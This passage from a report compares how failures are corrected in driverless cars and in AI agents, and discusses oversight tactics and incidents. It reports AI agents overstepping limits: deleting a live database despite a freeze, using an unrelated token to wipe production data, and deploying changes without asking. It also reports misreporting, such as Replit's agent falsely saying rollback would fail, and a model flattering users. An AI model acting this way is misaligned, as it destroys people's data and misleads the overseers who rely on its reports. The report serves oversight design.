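| Cruise taxi pulls over with a person underneath | 950 | October 2, 2023 | Recall about 5 weeks later | Never tested in public driverless service |
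| Waymo passes school buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | All cars within 56 days | Violations continued |
| Waymo enters freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | All cars within 79 days | No, recurred in November |
| Waymo drives into flooded road | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Restrictions the same day | Final remedy still pending in May |
| Autopilot does too little to prevent misuse | 2,031,220 | August 13, 2021 | Updates began after 28 months | Doubtful |
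| FSD fails to warn of poor visibility | 3,203,754 | November 28, 2023 | Date unknown to NHTSA in March 2026 | At best partly |

Waymo got repairs to its cars much faster than Tesla did. It owns all of them, so it never had to notify customers or wait for them to install anything. Tesla's update reached most owners quickly, but not all of them. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists about 209,000 cars without it at the first count in early 2024 and nearly 24,000 at the end of 2025.

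Waymo's 3,067 cars spent at most about 172,000 car-days with the school-bus fault after the first known event. The 209,000 Teslas still waiting for their update passed that total in a single day. The gap in exposure is smaller than the gap in car-days, because a taxi drives many more miles a day than a private car and owners use Autopilot only some of the time. Still, a fault in a widely sold product can do a lot of damage even when only a small fraction of owners are waiting for the fix.

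Waymo's fast repairs were not necessarily durable. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the school-bus fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

The school-bus case in which a remote agent misinformed a Waymo suggests one reason. It happened in Austin on January 12, 2026, after the fix. The car correctly stopped and asked whether the bus had active signals, and the agent, in Michigan, answered "No". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

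The November update could not have prevented this, because it addressed cases in which the car's software decided on its own to make room for the bus. Waymo may have fixed that fault while others with the same result remained. NHTSA is investigating the causes and has not concluded that the fix was inadequate.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act.

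The construction-zone fix failed more plainly. Every affected car had the new software by June 29, more than four months before the November incidents that led to California's freeway ban. Those incidents happened even though Waymo had also improved its information about planned closures and given remote agents more ability to help.

Tesla's repair was harder because it was trying to change drivers' behavior as well as software. Its December 2023 recall added more prominent warnings and extra checks, and could suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry on April 25, 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Tesla had said that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024)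 reported that the agency tested the warnings with the camera covered and found no difference in when they began before and after the update.

The remedy may have helped despite the 20 crashes. NHTSA counted 216 crashes in the same three categories (hitting something ahead, losing grip and accidentally turning off the steering) in roughly the year to August 2023. At that rate, about 80 would have occurred in the four and a half months between the recall and the new inquiry. But many cars got the update partway through that period, and some crash reports arrive months late, so the real drop was probably smaller than from 80 to 20.

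These are the records of particular companies, and another maker of supervised cars might collect better data or monitor drivers more strictly. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use so freely. Owning the whole fleet would still be an advantage.

### Who has to answer

Waymo cannot blame a customer when its car passes a school bus. By the time it filed its recall report, it knew of 12 citations related to the fault. In Smith's view, the company drives through both its machines and its staff, so the remote agent's wrong answer in Michigan was also the company's mistake.

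The penalty can be unclear even when the responsible party is known. Morrison noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines and even jail, but Axios noted that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for the same thing. An ordinary traffic fine would mean little to a company worth billions. The real penalty is losing permission to operate, which can be severe, as Cruise's suspension shows.

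Responsibility for supervised cars is split between the driver and the manufacturer. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, Tesla described the driver as the operator and the problem as driver misuse. It agreed to the recall without accepting the agency's analysis. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. In effect, the agency held Tesla responsible for making misuse too easy, though the driver remained responsible for the driving.

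Courts then have to divide the blame in each case. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned one-third of the blame to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while Autopilot was on. The verdict came more than six years after the crash. Splitting the blame may be fair when both contributed, but it makes victims wait and gives each party a reason to blame the other.

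| Part | Narrow full autonomy | Broad partial autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Strong inside the company, but outsiders depend on its honesty | An alert driver notices at once, but the maker may learn months later or never |
| Halting | Strong for the fleet if the operator is willing; weak for a single stuck car | Immediate if the driver is alert; remote shutdown is possible but affects every customer |
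| Undoing | Cannot reverse injuries; slow to clear a blocked road | Cannot reverse injuries; a driver can usually clear the road |
| Repairing | Reaches every car within weeks, but major fixes have failed to hold | Slow to begin, misses some cars and also has to change drivers' behavior |
| Assigning responsibility | Clearly the company's, though penalties remain unsettled | Divided between driver and maker, often after years in court |

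## Correcting failures in AI agents

A company can often restore a file that an AI agent deleted, but nobody can reverse a car crash. However, a crash usually stops the car, whereas an agent can repeat a mistake across thousands of records before anyone looks. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A person could hardly have read a warning and reacted before most of the files were gone, so at that speed a good backup is more useful than an attentive supervisor.

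### What makes an action reversible

Suppose an online shop has an agent that issues refunds. If the agent sends $40 to the wrong customer, the shop needs that customer's cooperation to get it back. If the shop instead holds every refund for 24 hours before paying it, an employee can easily cancel a mistaken one during that time.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on how the tool works and how practical a rollback is. A manager's approval therefore doesn't make a refund more or less reversible.

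The same kind of agent can need different treatment in different jobs. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent, whose commits programmers can revert, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant, where reactions can't be undone. Under the framework, supervised agents don't need approval for each action if the actions can be reversed or the damage can be limited.

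Repetition can make a reversible action hard to reverse in practice. The number of mistakes is

wrong actions = actions per hour × share that are wrong × hours until somebody halts them.

Suppose a clerk issues 10 refunds an hour and an agent issues 1,000. Both misread a new returns policy, so one refund in five is wrong, and a supervisor notices after eight hours. The clerk has made 16 mistakes and the agent 1,600. If each mistake takes ten minutes to correct, the clerk's take less than three hours and the agent's take about 267.

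An undo period also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the period ends. A 24-hour delay does little for a shop that checks its refunds once a month. Some digital losses may have no remedy. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a finished season that reportedly can't air because an agent with access to the production server wiped it.

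### Six tactics for a refund agent

The shop could build its refund agent as a narrow product that handles only refunds, or as a general assistant that also has access to email, spreadsheets and a web browser. An employee might ask the general assistant to "sort out the complaints about last week's late deliveries".

Safin and Balta describe six tactics for designing such systems. Checkpoints, escalation and delegation change how much the agent does without a person. Tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging change what it can do.

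| Tactic | How it works | Narrow refund agent | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Work always pauses for a person at a fixed step | A manager approves each day's refunds | An employee approves the plan before any money moves |
| Escalation | The agent pauses when it judges that it needs a person | It passes on an order it can't match to a customer | It asks whether a complaint deserves a refund or an apology |
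| Delegation | Another agent does a subtask in place of a person | A second agent assesses photographs of damaged goods | Separate agents read complaints, find orders and draft replies |
| Tool provisioning | The designer adds or removes tools | It gets order lookup and refunds only | It gets the refund tool only for tasks that need it |
| Tool fencing | A tool rejects targets or values outside set limits | It can't refund more than the customer paid | The refund tool has the same limit, and email and browsing need their own |
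| Write staging | An action stays pending until a separate step makes it final | Refunds wait 24 hours | Refunds and emails wait in a queue |

Fencing is the most dependable of these because the tool enforces it, whatever the model attempts. Escalation works only if the agent recognises that it needs help. A checkpoint doesn't depend on that, but it relies on the person reviewing the work.

Delegation takes a person out of the process and can make mistakes harder to trace. If the photograph agent wrongly accepts a picture of an undamaged lamp and the refund agent then pays, the shop needs records from both to find out what went wrong. Safin and Balta therefore want designers to limit each agent's scope and preserve the audit trail between agents.

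Write staging requires a payment system that can hold a proposed refund separately from a final one. If the system can't, the shop can build its own queue, though customers will wait longer for their money.

A limit on each refund doesn't prevent the agent from repeating a mistake. With a cap of $50 per refund, 1,600 mistakes could still cost the shop $80,000. A daily limit of $2,000 on total refunds would keep the loss far smaller. It would also help the shop notice the problem, because refunds would stop unusually early in the day.

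These tactics are harder to apply to the general assistant because it may have several routes to the same result, while the narrow agent has only one. If the assistant can open a browser and find the password for the shop's payment provider, it could issue refunds on the provider's website, where the refund tool's limits don't apply. The designer would have to restrict every route to the money, including any that nobody has thought of.

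### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

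Moffatt, rather than the airline, revealed the failure. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt applied for the lower fare within a week and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The ruling gives no sign that the airline took the chatbot offline in the meantime.

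Nobody could undo the flights, but in February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. Moffatt had waited 15 months for this fairly small sum, which suggests that other customers with a similar loss might give up.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including the chatbot, told customers. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "remarkable". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of the site against another.

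The ruling has limited force as a precedent because it is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. *A Word of Caution*, from the Canadian law firm McMillan, adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defence.

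Air Canada's chatbot was a very narrow product that answered questions without an employee's approval, and Moffatt lost money by acting on its wrong answer. Fencing works poorly against wrong answers because a tool can check the size of a refund much more easily than whether a sentence is true. Air Canada could have reduced the risk by having the chatbot display the policy itself instead of paraphrasing it.

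### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. About nine days in, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

Lemkin was supervising the agent closely and had ordered a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. None of them could halt the agent, because they were only text for the model to interpret, and the agent still had full access to the database.

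When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data himself. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation. A person who relies on an agent to explain its own failure may give up on data that is still recoverable.

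Replit began its repairs within days. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, better restore functions and a mode that let users plan with the agent without allowing it to change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation was being tested and would reach all users automatically within weeks. According to Replit's documentation, users create a live database by turning on a setting when they publish an app. SaaStr welcomed the changes but said they still didn't let users enforce a true freeze.

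Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. SaaStr partly accepted blame, since its team had never imagined that the preview and live versions of the app shared one database. Replit was better placed to know the setup was dangerous, because it had designed it and was selling it to non-programmers.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. The company used Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the failure to April 24, 2026.

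The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion required an access token, a key that lets one program give instructions to another, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. The company's founder, Jer Crane, didn't know that the token could also delete data, according to his account in The Daily WTF.

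One command deleted PocketOS's database and its backups in nine seconds, so nobody had a chance to stop it. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

Recovery took much longer. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By April 27, Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but small businesses had already lost working hours.

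The case illustrates Safin and Balta's point about reversibility. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and also delays deleting backups. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the change on May 1, a week after the failure.

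A 48-hour delay would have been more than enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes. It would be less useful if an agent deleted something that a company opens only once a quarter, and it doesn't help when an agent fills a database with wrong information instead of deleting it.

Responsibility was much less clear than in the Air Canada case. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers. He said Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replied that it did, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Tom's Hardware read his post as an admission of some fault and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS had also left a powerful token where the agent could find it. Four companies contributed to the deletion, whereas disputes over supervised cars are usually between a driver and a manufacturer.

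Replit and Railway both repaired the systems around the agent rather than the model. Waymo rarely has that option because it doesn't control the roads. A deletion delay protects against mistakes by any model or employee, but only for that host's customers. Three months later, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

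Railway recommends its own agent as a safer alternative because the agent works with a specific set of tools and stages destructive changes for the user to review. These limits may leave gaps. In an unconfirmed complaint in *Incident Report*, the user murphycrews says that the agent misdiagnosed a missing storage bucket, created a new one, overwrote working credentials and deployed the result without asking. None of those steps is a deletion, which may be why the review didn't catch them.

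### One model behind many products

A shop's refund agent may do only one job, but its model may also run coding tools, tutors and other shops' agents. Most teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used a leading company's model without training it further. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that agents at every level of autonomy inherit the inaccuracy and inconsistency of the models they run on. Many narrow products that share a model can therefore fail in the same way at once.

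A shared model can make faults faster to fix, because a provider's correction reaches every product that uses the new version, much as one software release reaches all of Waymo's cars. But Waymo tests its driving software for its own taxis, while a model provider can't test an update against the returns policy of every shop that uses the model. The shop also may not know exactly what has changed.

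OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 because it made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company began reversing it three days after release. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The same behavior would be a serious problem in an agent that decides whether customers deserve refunds.

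Products can also get worse when the model hasn't changed. In August and September 2025, faults in the systems that run Claude lowered the quality of some of its answers. During the worst hour, Anthropic sent about 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different kind of request. A company whose agent began making odd mistakes that day could have searched its own code for hours without finding the cause.

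An update can improve a model on average and still cause trouble for one product. Suppose the shop tests both versions on 1,000 past cases. The old version gets 20 wrong. The new one gets only 15 wrong, but 10 of those are cases the old version got right. The shop's staff have learned to watch for the old mistakes, so they may miss the new ones.

Small tests can easily miss such changes. If an update breaks one case in 500, the chance that a test of 200 randomly chosen cases includes none of them is

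(1 − 1/500)^200 ≈ 0.67.

The shop would need about 1,500 cases to reduce that chance to 5%. Abdelwahab says Railway continuously tests its agent on real-world cases to catch this kind of regression. Such testing is easier for a narrow product, whose maker can collect 1,500 refund decisions with known answers. A general assistant does so many different things that any test covers only a small part of its work.

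A narrow product's limits also hold after a bad model update. If a new version of the model grants refunds too freely, a refund tool with a daily limit of $2,000 will still stop at $2,000. A shop using the tool can therefore limit its losses even if the failure begins in a model that thousands of companies share.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people rise as users give up control to an agent, and that developers should prefer semi-autonomous systems. They rank agents on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, chooses tools, and decides how long to keep working, respectively. At the highest level, which they call full autonomy, it writes and runs new code.

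Mitchell and colleagues then consider how each level of autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an accurate agent that can do more by itself saves people more time. But errors can compound over many steps, and harmful combinations of individually harmless actions become harder to foresee. At the first four levels, developers still control what code the agent can use and can block dangerous functions. An agent that writes its own code might get around those limits. They see no clear benefit that would justify this risk.

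The argument rests on concepts and examples, not measured failure rates. The paper's autonomy levels also depend more on what an agent can do than on whether a person approves its actions. A coding agent that writes and runs a script fits the description of the top level even if its user approves every command, although the fuller definition covers only code that goes beyond preset constraints. Nolla's acne agent would probably rank lower, even after doctors stop approving its prescriptions in advance. The argument therefore supports limiting an agent's scope at least as strongly as keeping a human involved.

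A person who approves an agent's actions may also have very little control over them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only about 14% of planted dangerous commands. Lemkin warned his agent eleven times and still lost his database. Such nominally semi-autonomous arrangements can make users appear responsible for actions they had no realistic way to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues offer a partial answer: they say that the advantage of semi-autonomous systems depends on how humans are involved, and they call for reliable override systems and clear boundaries. Their own historical example shows that useful involvement requires independent evidence. In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Someone looking at an unfamiliar command on a screen usually has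 no independent evidence to check it against.

Approval should therefore work better when the approver knows something the agent doesn't. Safin and Balta describe a tool that searches for public funding and first shows applicants a summary of their own project, including its location and the amount they need. Applicants can easily spot a mistake because they already know the details.

For reversible actions, a delay may stop more mistakes than an approval prompt. Suppose the refund agent proposes 100 wrong refunds. If a manager catches 14% of them, 86 get through. If the shop instead holds refunds for a day and finds 80% of the mistakes in that time, 20 get through. Using both would reduce this to about 17, assuming the shop finds the same share of the mistakes the manager misses. The 80% is invented, but a daily search for unusual refunds can use information that wasn't available when each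 refund was proposed, such as a sudden rise in the total.

Approval is still useful for actions that nobody can undo. About 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, someone overseeing an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would have to check only about eight, few enough to read carefully, but those eight are hard to identify. At PocketOS, the agent treated deleting a live database as a routine fix in a test environment, so a system that relied on the agent's judgement might never have sent that command for approval.
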